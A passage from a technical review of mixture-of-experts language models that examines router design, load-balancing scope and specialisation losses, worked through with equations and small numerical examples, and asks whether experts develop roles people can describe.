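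The derivation assumes that the softmax covers only the selected experts, which is equivalent to rescaling their weights to sum to one. If a model skips the rescaling, every score affects the denominator, and the rows for unselected experts also change slightly. AdamW, a common optimiser, rescales each coordinate of an update separately. Ahrac and colleagues accept that under AdamW a shared history motivates the coupling but does not guarantee aligned weights.

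They find signs of it in trained models. In OLMoE (an open research model), DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a higher router score goes with a stronger response from the selected expert's input neurons. Selected experts respond more strongly than unselected ones in all 16 layers of OLMoE, but in DeepSeek-V4-Flash one of the two measures shows almost no average difference. The best evidence comes from an intervention that held routing fixed and removed the part of each selected expert's input that lies along its router row. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction. In the remaining layer, the loss fell slightly.

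This gives some hope of inferring experts' roles from routing, because the router responds to information that the expert also uses. That information may still be hard to describe, since a router row can be a weighted sum of unrelated features, such as Spanish verbs and closing brackets.

Ahrac and colleagues also replaced the learned router with a running average of the hidden states that each expert had received. Each token went to the experts whose averages it most resembled, with a small adjustment for load. In a model with a billion parameters, training perplexity rose only from 15.01 to 15.40. This router never takes into account which expert predicts a token best, which is the signal that drives the loop of Rizhen Hu and colleagues. Sorting by resemblance therefore seems to be enough for most of the performance, with the experts adapting to the tokens they get. (Similar perplexity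 doesn't prove that the two routers divide the tokens in similar ways.)

### A linear router follows the hidden states

If resemblance matters this much, we also need to know what makes two hidden states similar. Xi Wang and colleagues argue that specialisation is a property of the hidden states rather than the routing design. Their Proposition 1 follows in a few steps from the router being a matrix $W_r$.

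1. For two hidden states $x$ and $x'$, the difference in scores is $W_r x - W_r x' = W_r(x - x')$.
2. A matrix can stretch a vector only by a limited factor, written $\lVert W_r \rVert$. The scores therefore differ by at most $\lVert W_r \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$.
3. This bound can be too loose, because the router may respond strongly to directions in which real hidden states hardly vary. So split $x - x'$ into a part along the main directions of variation, $\Pi(x-x')$, and a remainder.
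4. Bounding the two parts separately gives

$$\lVert W_r x - W_r x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert W_r \Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(x - x') \rVert \;+\; \lVert W_r (I - \Pi)(x - x') \rVert$$

When the main directions capture nearly all the variation, the last term is small, and similar hidden states must get similar scores.

Tokens with similar router scores usually go to the same experts, but not always. In the four-expert router from the worked example, with rows (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.5, −0.2) and (1, −1), the hidden state (2, 1.02) goes to experts 2 and 1, while (2, 0.98) goes to experts 2 and 4, because experts 1 and 4 are nearly tied for second place. Near-ties also affect routing in real models. When Xi Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048, the top expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 per cent of tokens.

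The proposition also doesn't hold in reverse, because hidden states can share experts without being similar. With the same router, the distant hidden states (1, 2) and (5, 6) both go to experts 1 and 2. In a layer with 32 experts and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, at least 2,016 independent directions have no effect on any score, so very different tokens can get the same scores. The paper's abstract calls hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The proposition supports "sufficient", except for near-ties, but not "necessary", and the paper itself stresses that different hidden states can share experts.

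This asymmetry is the main obstacle to inferring an expert's role from the tokens routed to it. A single topic can describe an expert only if the converse holds, meaning that tokens sent to the same expert are alike.

Routing also changes the hidden states during training. *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2022) shows that the routing gradient flows back into the hidden state and tends to pull it towards the router rows of the experts it uses. Sharing an expert can therefore make tokens more alike. This weakens the claim that specialisation belongs to the hidden states alone, and it gives regularisers another way to have an effect.

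### What load balancing removes

Proposition 2 of Xi Wang and colleagues concerns directions that every token in a batch has in common. Write each hidden state as $x_j = \mu + \xi_j$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and the individual parts $\xi_j$ average to zero. Suppose that the only goal is to make the average routing probabilities equal. For small scores $z$, the softmax is nearly linear:

$$\text{softmax}(z) \approx \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} + \frac{1}{N}\left(z - \bar z\,\mathbf{1}\right)$$

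where $\bar z$ is the mean score and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. When we average over the batch, the $\xi_j$ cancel and only the scores from $\mu$ remain. If $\mu$ gives four experts scores of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, their average probabilities are about 0.325, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.175. The imbalance disappears only if $\mu$ gives every expert the same score, in which case it has no influence on routing.

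The proof uses a simplified balancing loss and ignores the language-modelling objective, so Xi Wang and colleagues expect real routers to show the effect only partially. It still gives a reason why balancing scope matters. In a large mixed batch, $\mu$ contains only what all text has in common, but in a single German article it also contains whatever marks the text as German. Balancing each article separately therefore pushes the router to sort by what varies within a text, such as token type.

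Ahrac and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They trained two models from the same starting point, one with a load-balancing loss and one that balanced load by adjusting a bias for each expert. With the loss, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 in the three layers they examined, compared with 0.13 to 0.32 without it. They conclude that the loss aligns rows that should be distinct, and so weakens specialisation.

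But rows can be similar without sorting tokens more weakly. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine of 0.96, yet the difference between the two scores is unchanged for every hidden state. Proposition 2 allows all rows to share a large component like this. The cause of the similarity is also uncertain. The first model had a second penalty, the router z-loss, which discourages large scores, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the balancing penalty. The balancing gradients push busy experts' scores down and idle experts' scores up, so for any token they sum to zero across experts. The z-loss pushes all the scores the same way, so it could produce a shared component more directly.

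### One domain or many fragments

Lasy and colleagues point out that text contains far more fine-grained kinds of input ("micro-domains", such as names of diseases or surgical procedures) than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. The domain specialisation hypothesis predicts that an expert's micro-domains are related, and the superposed specialisation hypothesis predicts that they are not. Lasy and colleagues favour the superposed hypothesis, partly because of experiments with written descriptions and partly because of two theoretical arguments.

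One argument borrows the idea of superposition from research on ordinary networks. Suppose a network represents its input as a list of numbers, and each feature of the input, such as "is a surname", as a direction in the space those numbers define. With two numbers, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but the network can fit three features by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is present, reading off the three features gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network can set the negative values to zero. If A and B are both present, each reads as only 0.5. This interference does little harm if features rarely occur together.

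In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied this in toy models that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Only features that go to the same expert compete for space and can interfere with each other. Lasy and colleagues infer that training should favour putting dissimilar micro-domains in the same expert. A token rarely involves both cookery and C code, so one expert could hold a separate computation for each with little interference.

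The argument is incomplete because an expert processes one token at a time, so interference depends on whether two features appear in the same hidden state. "Is Monday" and "is Tuesday" are closely related but almost never appear together. Low interference therefore favours features that exclude each other, whether or not they are related. The argument works better for broad features of context, such as "medical text" and "anatomy", which often occur together.

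But sending related inputs to the same expert also has an advantage, because they often need the same computation and the expert then has to learn it only once. Kawata and colleagues' result depends on clusters that need different functions. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts gather inputs with similar content or inputs that need similar processing. Pressure from interference may also be weaker inside experts than in ordinary layers, since Herbst and colleagues find that a single neuron in an expert is often enough to detect a concept. This finding is compatible with the superposed hypothesis, because an expert could use separate neurons for each of several unrelated jobs.

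The toy models cannot show whether routers group related features, because their features occur independently and no two are more closely related than any others. When Chaudhari and colleagues set the starting router so that each expert received five randomly chosen features, each expert ended up cleanly representing only the most important of its own features. An expert's role can therefore be arbitrary, reflecting the router's starting weights rather than any relationship between features.

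Lasy and colleagues also argue that balancing over small batches, which cover few topics, spreads each topic across the experts. Proposition 2 supports this, though the effect depends on the balancing scope rather than the batch size itself. Lasy and colleagues give OLMoE's batch size as four million tokens, enough to cover many topics, so the argument applies to OLMoE only if the loss balances load over much smaller portions of the batch. *Let's Scale Step by Step* also found that experts can divide tokens by domain while their total load stays even.

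The balancing argument is also not enough to establish the superposed hypothesis. If every topic spreads over all the experts, no expert specialises in a single topic, but an expert might still have one role that is easy to describe, such as handling punctuation from every topic.

Proposition 1 is compatible with both hypotheses because it requires similar hidden states to go to similar experts but allows dissimilar ones to go there too. Top-k routing with k > 1 makes it easier for one expert to receive dissimilar states. Chaudhari and colleagues show that when each token goes to a single expert, the hidden states sent to that expert form one convex cone, so a blend of any two of them also goes there. When each token goes to several experts, the hidden states sent to each expert form a union of such cones, and a blend of two of them may go elsewhere.

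### What a regulariser can change

Losses that only reward decisive routing don't change which tokens the router treats as similar. In the worked example, tripling every entry of the router matrix raises the first expert's probability for the token "cell" from 0.64 to 0.95, but every token still goes to the same experts. The cross-layer loss also rewards consistent pairings, but it too strengthens whatever division is already forming. If an expert's inputs are a mixture of unrelated fragments, these losses lead the router to send it the same mixture with higher probability.

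An overlap penalty can move the boundaries between experts because it affects which expert is best at a token and how the hidden states develop. It does not favour boundaries that match human categories, so any improvement in readability would come from luck or from useful computations happening to follow those categories.

Looser balancing changes which similarities the router can use. When balancing is applied over a wide scope, the router may sort by language if that lowers the prediction loss, but balancing doesn't require it to.

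Only domain or document constraints directly specify which inputs the router should treat as alike. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) averages the router's probabilities over all sequences in a batch with the same domain label, then rewards high Jensen-Shannon divergence between the domain averages. Training can increase this divergence by changing the router or by moving the domains' hidden states apart. Xi Wang and colleagues write that we should not expect routing to match human standards of similarity without an explicit objective of this kind, and they cite this method as the exception. A document constraint needs no labels, and limits each document to a shared pool of experts whatever the router's scores are.

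However, these constraints act on groups of experts. A loss that separates code from medicine does not determine how the router divides code among the code experts. The division within a domain still depends on the hidden states, the experts' early advantages and the starting weights.

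## Training experiments that push experts apart without using categories

Most specialisation regularisers use no information about domains, so researchers have to measure whether people would recognise the groups that form, but most experiments with these regularisers measured something else.

Expert roles are easiest to check in small image classifiers, because every picture has a known class. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gaertner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, found that ordinary training divided even simple datasets, such as handwritten digits, among experts in unintuitive ways. They added a penalty based on the similarity between samples, which encourages the gating network to send similar pictures to the same expert and dissimilar pictures to different ones. This kind of penalty doesn't use the classes, so it helps only to the extent that similar pictures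 belong to the same class. Pixel-by-pixel distance, for example, is a poor guide to digits. A thin "1" shifted sideways by the width of its stroke no longer overlaps the original, which may be closer to a "7" that crosses it. But researchers can at least list which digits each expert receives and see whether the split makes sense. Text has no single agreed list of classes, and the main language-model studies relied on other evidence.

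### What the losses reward

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that load balancing makes experts too similar. They say it sends tokens to experts that don't suit them, so the experts learn much the same things and there is less reason to route a token to one rather than another. They keep the load-balancing loss and add two more losses, one for the experts and one for the router.

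Their orthogonality loss compares the outputs of experts that process the same token. In the form that their appendix describes, it projects each output onto each of the others and adds up the squared lengths:

$$L_o = \sum_{x}\sum_{i \neq j} \left\lVert \frac{E_i(x)\cdot E_j(x)}{E_j(x)\cdot E_j(x)}\,E_j(x) \right\rVert^2$$

The inner sum covers only the experts selected for token $x$. Suppose two experts output (2, 1) and (1, 0). Projecting the first onto the second gives (2, 0), with a squared length of 4, and projecting the second onto the first gives (0.8, 0.4), with a squared length of 0.8. The penalty is 4.8, and it would be zero if the outputs were at right angles. Halving both outputs would also reduce it to 1.2, so training can reduce this loss without making the experts more different.

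The overlap penalty of Rizhen Hu and colleagues avoids this problem by using cosine similarity, which ignores length. It compares the experts' internal activations $z_i(x)$, which are the responses of an expert's neurons before the expert combines them into an output:

$$R_{\text{sp}}(x) = \sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{i \neq j} \cos\big(z_i(x),\, z_j(x)\big)^2$$

The penalty squares each cosine, so a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.81 and a cosine of 0.1 adds only 0.01. It therefore falls mainly on near-copies.

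Both penalties apply only to experts that process the same token. In the medium-sized model of Rizhen Hu and colleagues, each token uses 4 of 64 experts, so the loss compares 6 of the 2,016 possible pairs per token.

Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025) object in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* that experts can produce orthogonal outputs without being specialised. Orthogonality does not constrain how strongly each expert responds, and random vectors with many dimensions are usually close to orthogonal. Two random vectors of 2,048 numbers, for example, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, positive or negative. Two untrained experts would therefore nearly satisfy an orthogonality penalty despite having no division of labour.

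The other two losses act on the router. The variance loss of Guo and colleagues is

$$L_v = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w_i(x) - \bar w_i\big)^2$$

where $w_i(x)$ is the weight of expert $i$ in the output for token $x$ (zero if the router did not select it) and $\bar w_i$ is its average over the batch. Suppose two experts both process four tokens, two from code and two from medical text. If all the weights are 0.5, the loss is 0. If expert 1 has a weight of 0.9 for the code tokens and 0.1 for the medical ones, and expert 2 has the rest, the loss is −0.64. But it is also −0.64 if expert 1 has a weight of 0.9 for one code token and one medical token. The loss rewards strong preferences, whatever they are.

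Rizhen Hu and colleagues present their cross-layer coupling loss as a reward for consistent paths through the network. For each expert $i$ in layer $\ell$, it multiplies the expert's probability by the probabilities of experts in the next layer:

$$R_{\text{cp}}(x) = -\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}_i} p_i^{(\ell)}(x)\; p_j^{(\ell+1)}(x)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\mathcal{T}_i$ contains the $k$ experts in the next layer whose joint probability with expert $i$ is highest. This formula is simpler than it looks.

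1. For a given expert $i$, the factor $p_i^{(\ell)}$ is the same for every $j$. The set $\mathcal{T}_i$ is therefore always the next layer's top $k$ experts, whichever expert $i$ is.
2. The probabilities $p_i^{(\ell)}$ sum to one over all the experts in a layer, so they drop out.
3. What remains is the total probability of the top $k$ experts in each layer after the first, with a minus sign.

For example, let $k = 1$ and let two adjacent layers have probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). Multiplying each first-layer probability by the second layer's highest probability, 0.6, gives 0.42 and 0.18, which add up to 0.6. Changing the first layer to (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.30 and 0.30, which have the same sum. The text around the formula suggests summing only over selected experts. That version multiplies the result by the selected experts' total probability in the earlier layer, but it still doesn't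 favour any particular pairing.

As printed, the coupling loss rewards decisive routing within layers. Heat maps in the paper show clearer pairings between layers 7 and 8 of a small model trained with this loss. More decisive routing could explain the added clarity, because Rizhen Hu and colleagues find that pairings also form without the loss. A router that sorted words by length could do as well on either router loss as one that sorted them by topic.

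### Performance improves, mostly

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three released models (DeepSeek-MoE-16B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight-16B-A3B) with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. They compared their losses with four existing training methods on 11 benchmarks, and theirs gave the highest accuracy in 29 of the 33 model-benchmark pairs. Some gains were large, such as on school mathematics problems, where DeepSeek-MoE-16B scored 35.0 per cent with their losses, 15.7 per cent with ordinary load balancing and 30.1 per cent with the best of the other methods.

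Rizhen Hu and colleagues saw much smaller gains when they fine-tuned the two DeepSeek models with Guo and colleagues' losses to compare them with their own method. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose by less than one point on each model, compared with 3.9 and 4.6 points with Hu and colleagues' losses. The two papers' set-ups clearly differ, since DeepSeek-MoE-16B with ordinary load balancing scores 29 per cent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in one paper and 41 per cent in the other.

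Rizhen Hu and colleagues also trained models from scratch on 30 to 50 billion tokens of web text. In these runs, the orthogonality and variance losses made perplexity slightly worse at every size:

| Added to the load-balancing loss | 16 experts | 64 experts | 96 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.01 | 12.50 | 9.68 |
| Orthogonality and variance losses (Guo and colleagues) | 14.27 | 12.71 | 9.84 |
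| Overlap penalty and coupling loss (Rizhen Hu and colleagues) | 13.75 | 12.27 | 9.48 |
| Router z-loss | 13.80 | 12.33 | 9.52 |
| Z-loss, overlap penalty and coupling loss | 13.63 | 12.17 | 9.42 |

Rizhen Hu and colleagues blame the variance loss, which they say increases the spread of the router's raw scores without limit. But Guo and colleagues' formula uses normalised weights, which can't exceed 1. If the comparison followed their description instead of the formula, it tested a different loss.

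In their abstract, Rizhen Hu and colleagues report that the two newer losses improve perplexity by up to about 2.7 per cent, but that figure includes the effect of the z-loss, an existing penalty on large router scores. Without the z-loss, the two losses improve perplexity by at most 2.1 per cent. The gains are small but probably real, since repeated runs with different random seeds varied by only 0.01 to 0.02.

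Tests of each loss alone give better evidence of what caused the improvement. In the 64-expert model, perplexity fell from 12.50 to 12.44 with the overlap penalty, which makes experts respond differently, and to 12.33 with the coupling loss, which rewards decisive routing. The z-loss also lowered it to 12.33. Most of the improvement therefore came from the coupling loss.

The benefits carry over to a stronger model. When Rizhen Hu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 38 billion tokens, the model solved six more of 164 programming problems, raising its score from 92.1 to 95.7 per cent. Accuracy rose by about a point or less on most other tests and fell by half a point on humanities questions.

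These results give developers a reason to use such losses, but they say little about readable roles.

### Distinct experts with unreadable roles

Guo and colleagues do offer more direct evidence about the experts, reporting that their losses reduce "expert overlap" by up to 45 per cent, to a score below 0.3. To calculate it, they label each token's embedding (the vector that represents it) with an expert, find its nearest neighbours, and count how many have a different label. A score of 0.3 means that 30 per cent of a typical token's neighbours belong to other experts.

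The labels here are experts, not topics or token types, so the score doesn't measure grouping by category. It may still help show whether tokens that share an expert are alike, which theory leaves open. Whether it does depends on which vectors count as embeddings. If they are the hidden states that the router takes as input, low overlap means that similar tokens mostly share an expert. If they are the experts' outputs, the orthogonality loss pushes them apart directly, so a lower score is almost automatic.

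Even with hidden states, the score depends only on close neighbours. Suppose medical, nursing, Python and C texts form four tight clumps at positions 0, 5, 10 and 15 along a line. One router sends medicine and nursing to expert 1, and Python and C to expert 2. A second router sends medicine and Python to expert 1, and nursing and C to expert 2. Under both routers, all of a token's nearest neighbours share its expert, so the overlap is 0. Both routers can also be perfectly decisive and perfectly balanced, with experts whose outputs would be at right angles on any token. But a person could sum up only the first router's experts as "health" and "code". The second router's experts differ from each other just as completely, but a person would have to describe each one by listing its subjects.

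The silhouette score does distinguish the two routers, because it compares a token with everything else its expert receives. With experts as the labels, the score is 0.73 for the first router and 0.25 for the second. Guo and colleagues find that their losses also improve this score in all three models, which is better evidence of coherent experts than the fall in overlap. The score doesn't identify what an expert's tokens have in common, and a person may not be able to name it.

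Other parts of their evidence are harder to interpret. They conclude that load balancing alone makes experts less distinct, but in the sentence that gives the figures, the silhouette score and the routing variance are higher with load balancing, which contradicts that conclusion. They also report that their losses increase routing variance by more than 150 per cent, and they treat this as a sign of more discriminating routing. But their appendix defines routing variance as how far the experts' average probabilities over all tokens depart from an even spread. By that formula, a higher score means less even use of the experts, and a router that put all its probability for each token on one expert would still score 0 if it used the experts equally.

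The paper's cluster plots show the tokens assigned to the three busiest experts along the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. The three groups overlap heavily, which Guo and colleagues read as a lack of specialisation. These plots come from baseline models, so they illustrate the problem rather than the effect of the new losses. They also understate how well a router separates tokens. When a linear router sends each token to one expert, a flat boundary always separates the hidden states sent to expert 1 from those sent to expert 2. A plot of two directions out of thousands can easily hide that boundary.

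Rizhen Hu and colleagues make a better case for a link with readable roles, although they don't aim for interpretability. One of the two problems they try to fix is routing ambiguity, in which the router sends nearly identical inputs to different experts. This would make any short description of an expert unreliable. If the router sent "measles" to one expert and "mumps" to another for no clear reason, a reader who knew that the first expert handled diseases would often be wrong about which words it receives. More consistent routing should make such descriptions more reliable.

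However, their measurements don't test this directly. They give the share of tokens that keep the same top expert between two points in training, 1,000 steps apart. Early in training, this share is 47.5 per cent with load balancing alone and 49.0 per cent with the two added losses. By the last interval, the figures are 90.1 and 90.7 per cent. So the routing settles slightly sooner with the added losses, but it can settle into any pattern, since a router that permanently assigned each word in the vocabulary to a random expert would score 100 per cent.

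The paper also claims lower routing entropy and less overlap between activations, but it gives no entropy values. Its evidence on overlap is the value of the overlap penalty itself, which falls further when the coupling loss is also used. The coupling loss also improves when the overlap penalty is present, so the two losses at least don't work against each other.

Inference speed provides some independent evidence that routing became more regular. Rizhen Hu and colleagues placed experts that often fire in sequence on the same device and grouped texts by their early routing choices. In the largest model, this made no difference to the speed of the baseline, but the model with the added losses ran 5 to 8 per cent faster, presumably because the choice of expert in one layer had become a better predictor of the choice in the next. That helps an engineer who already knows the first choice, but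 not a person who has only the text and a description of the expert.

Rizhen Hu and colleagues suggest that paths form because the routers in all layers approximate a natural division in text, with some tokens carrying mathematical reasoning, others syntax and others factual knowledge. If so, sharper routing might well bring out roles that people recognise. To look for such a division, they sorted the hidden states in each layer into eight equal clusters and checked whether tokens stayed in matching clusters from one layer to the next. This tests whether the clusters persist through the network, but not whether any cluster corresponds to mathematics or syntax, which they could have checked by labelling a sample of the tokens.

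### Routers that keep similar tokens together

Another approach changes how the router measures similarity. *Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts* (Nielsen, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that tokens in a group may be alike in only some of the numbers in their hidden states. An ordinary router adds up the contributions of all the numbers, so the irrelevant ones can outweigh the relevant ones.

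Their adaptive clustering router gives more weight to the numbers on which a group agrees. Suppose a token went to expert $a$ in the previous layer. For each position $q$ in the hidden state, the method measures the spread $s_{qa}$ of the values among all the tokens that went to expert $a$. The router in the current layer then scores expert $i$ as

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_q \frac{x_q\, r_{iq}}{s_{qa}}$$

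where $x_q$ is the token's value at position $q$ and $r_{iq}$ is the matching entry in expert $i$'s router row. If every spread were 1, this would be an ordinary router.

For example, suppose a token has the hidden state (1, 2) and two experts have router rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). An ordinary router gives scores of 1 and 2 and picks expert 2. If the tokens that shared an expert in the previous layer have spreads of 0.5 in the first dimension and 1.5 in the second, the scores become 1/0.5 = 2 and 2/1.5 = 1.33, and the router picks expert 1. The spreads are computed from the data, so the method adds no parameters to train. It can't work in the first mixture-of-experts layer because there is no earlier assignment to use.

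Nielsen and colleagues derive the weights from a clustering problem. They hold the assignment of tokens fixed and find the weights that bring each expert's tokens as close together as possible, adding a term to stop all the weight from going to one position. The best weight for a position is inversely proportional to the spread plus a constant, but the router uses the simpler $1/s_{qa}$. They also prove that if the tokens form well-separated bell-shaped clusters, the chance of sending a token to the wrong expert falls exponentially as the distance between clusters grows.

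The method should help where an expert already has one coherent group of tokens, but it could also preserve a mixture. If expert $a$ receives both medical text and Python, the positions that distinguish the two vary a lot among its tokens, so the next router gives those positions less weight. This makes the two kinds of text harder to separate, and the router may send both to the same expert again. The clustering problem has the same limitation, because its solution gives the best weights for whatever groups the router has formed.

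Nielsen and colleagues report that their router gives faster training and better final results than standard routers on encyclopaedia text and on classifying bank customers' questions. Their most relevant evidence for interpretability is a set of images with each small patch coloured by expert. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts image model, one expert processes large parts of both the foreground and the background, and almost all of the pictures of a stingray and a shark. With the new router, the colours distinguish the animals from the background, and Nielsen and colleagues describe one expert as specialising in the foreground.

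This is the clearest answer to the worry that experts can be distinct without being interpretable, because a reader can look at a picture and see a plausible role. But the reader infers that role from a few selected examples, as with the lists of top inputs that Shazeer and colleagues published in 2017. An expert that covers a stingray might respond to foregrounds or to smooth grey surfaces, and a few images aren't enough to tell which. Measuring the expert's assignments across many pictures with hand-drawn object outlines would show how much of the foreground it receives and how much else it handles. For text, each word could be coloured by its expert, but the pattern would be harder to judge by eye.

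Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, also aim to treat similar tokens similarly. Their loss pushes the rows of the router matrix towards being at right angles to each other and equal in length. If the rows are at right angles and have length one, the distance between two tokens' scores equals the distance between the tokens within the space that the rows span. As with any linear router, differences outside that space still have no effect on routing, so tokens that share an expert may have little in common.

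Pushing router rows towards right angles may also help less than it seems to. Lv and colleagues found that the rows in their ordinary model already had an average absolute cosine of only 0.15, and that a loss that forced them closer to right angles gave limited gains. Their model used a load-balancing loss throughout, which makes it less likely that a load-balancing loss alone produced the much more similar rows that Ahrac and colleagues saw in one of their models.

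### Matching the router to its experts

Lv and colleagues locate the problem in the link between the two parts of the layer. The router never sees the experts' weights, so its row for an expert may be a poor summary of what that expert responds to. Their expert-router coupling loss treats each router row, with a little random noise, as a stand-in for the tokens that the expert receives. It feeds every row to every expert and records the strength of the response. If $M_{ij}$ is the response of expert $j$ to the row of expert $i$, the loss is

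$$L_{\text{ERC}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}\Big[\max(M_{ij} - \alpha M_{ii},\,0) + \max(M_{ji} - \alpha M_{ii},\,0)\Big]$$

The first term penalises other experts' responses to row $i$ when they are too strong, and the second does the same for expert $i$'s responses to other experts' rows. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strict the loss is. Suppose expert 1 responds to its own row with a strength of 5 and to expert 2's row with a strength of 6. With $\alpha = 1$, the limit is 5, so the response to expert 2's row adds 1 to the sum. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the limit is 3, so it adds 3.

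This mismatch was common in an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters. Lv and colleagues had to raise $\alpha$ to 5 before the loss reached zero in every layer, although 3 was enough in most. Training with the loss at $\alpha = 1$ brought it to zero in every layer and improved average accuracy. In a model with 15 billion parameters, training with the loss raised the MMLU score from 63.2 to 64.6 per cent and a mathematics score from 25.7 to 26.1 per cent.

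A closer match makes routing a better indicator of what an expert responds to, but an expert that responds to a mixture of unrelated inputs stays just as hard to describe.

Lv and colleagues support their claim of greater specialisation with a plot of the experts' weights. Each point is one neuron's input weights, coloured by expert. The points from the ordinary model are mixed together, while those from the model with the new loss form a distinct cluster for each expert. But the loss itself can produce such clusters. It rewards a strong response to the expert's own router row, which the expert's neurons can achieve by all adding a component along that row. They would then cluster even if they otherwise detected quite different things. The plot contains no tokens, and Lv and colleagues do not compare the experts' inputs with any categories.

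Their most useful finding for this question may be that pushing experts further apart can reduce performance. In the model with 64 experts, every value of $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 1 beat the ordinary model, but 1, the least strict, worked best. With 256 experts, the best value was 0.5. Lv and colleagues' explanation is that every token needs a good team of experts. When a layer has few experts, each has to be fairly general, while experts in a larger layer can be narrower. A developer who tunes $\alpha$ for accuracy will therefore often stop short of the greatest possible separation. The value that makes roles easiest to describe could be different again, and finding it would require scoring descriptions at each setting.

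## Training experiments that allow or require experts to follow domains

Losses that push experts apart don't determine what each expert specialises in. Other training experiments deal with domains directly. Some stop the load-balancing loss from splitting domains across experts. Others use labels or document boundaries to keep text from the same domain together.

### How much text to balance over

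Suppose router B from the earlier examples is training on two devices, one holding a sequence of code and the other a sequence of medical text. It sends 45 per cent of the code tokens to each of experts 1 and 2 and 5 per cent to each of experts 3 and 4, and it does the reverse for medicine. If its average probabilities match these shares, the load-balancing loss on the code sequence alone is

$$4 \times (0.45^2 + 0.45^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2) = 1.64$$

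The medical sequence gives the same figure. The minimum is 1, and the router can only reach it by sending a quarter of each text's tokens to every expert, which scatters both topics. However, the original routing already scores 1 over the two sequences together, because each expert gets a quarter of all the tokens.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, tested what happens when the balancing scope widens from one device to the whole batch. Their devices share the fraction of tokens that each expert receives, but keep their own average probabilities. With $D$ devices, the loss becomes

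$$L = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i\,P_i^{(j)}$$

where $\bar f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the whole batch and $P_i^{(j)}$ is its average probability on device $j$. In the example every $\bar f_i$ is 1/4, so the loss on the code device is just the sum of its four probabilities. That sum is 1 however the router spreads the code, so the penalty no longer pushes on it at all. The method is cheap because the devices exchange only one number per expert. If the hardware has to process a batch in several rounds, a running count of earlier choices gives a good approximation.

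Perplexity improved in all three sizes of model:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Narrow scope (sequences) | Perplexity | Wide scope (sequences) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 512 | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 | 7.347 | 512 | 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 512 | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 128, plus running count | 5.779 |

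A wider scope also includes more tokens, which makes the estimate of each expert's share less noisy. To separate this effect from that of mixing texts, Qiu and colleagues estimated the shares from a random sample of the whole batch, with no more tokens than one device holds. In the setting of the table's first row, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, almost as good as the full batch, so the benefit comes from the mixture of texts, not the number of tokens. Weakening the penalty was no substitute for widening the scope, since cutting its weight to an eighth at the narrow scope lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159.

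Perplexity improved more when the scope was widened earlier. In runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 with a scope of 2 sequences throughout and 7.199 with a scope of 512. Switching from 2 to 512 after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, a little over half of the gain, and switching halfway gave a third of it. Routers seem to settle early, so a developer who wants domains to have their own experts should allow that from the start.

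Qiu and colleagues counted how often each expert was chosen for code, mathematics and English literature to see whether domains got their own experts. With narrow balancing, no expert's frequency exceeded 0.15 in any of the three. With wide balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most frequently chosen experts, and these hardly overlapped with the experts chosen most often for code. Few experts were chosen especially often for general English text.

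Qiu and colleagues call this specialisation interpretable but acknowledge that they did not validate it rigorously. Their counts show which experts are used most for each domain, but an expert can be among the most used for mathematics and still process mostly other text. The shared experts for Chinese may also reflect the language rather than any topic.

Wide balancing slowed the training of the 43-billion-parameter model by 5.8 per cent, mainly because some devices had more work than others at any given moment. Adding back a very weak narrow penalty cut the slowdown to 2.6 per cent and barely changed the perplexity.

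### Eight languages and 32 experts

Falke and colleagues built their MoE Routing Testbed from domains that hardly overlap, because specialisation by domain is hard to score when the domains overlap. Their training data is equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, which they chose because these languages use different scripts. The model has a single layer of 32 experts and sends each token to four of them, so each language could have four experts to itself.

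They trained 98 versions, varying the balancing method, its strength and its scope, from 1 sequence to all 64 in the batch. For each version they recorded routing purity (the average share of an expert's tokens that comes from its commonest language) and how evenly the router used the experts. For $N$ experts with shares $f_i$ of the tokens, their measure of even use is

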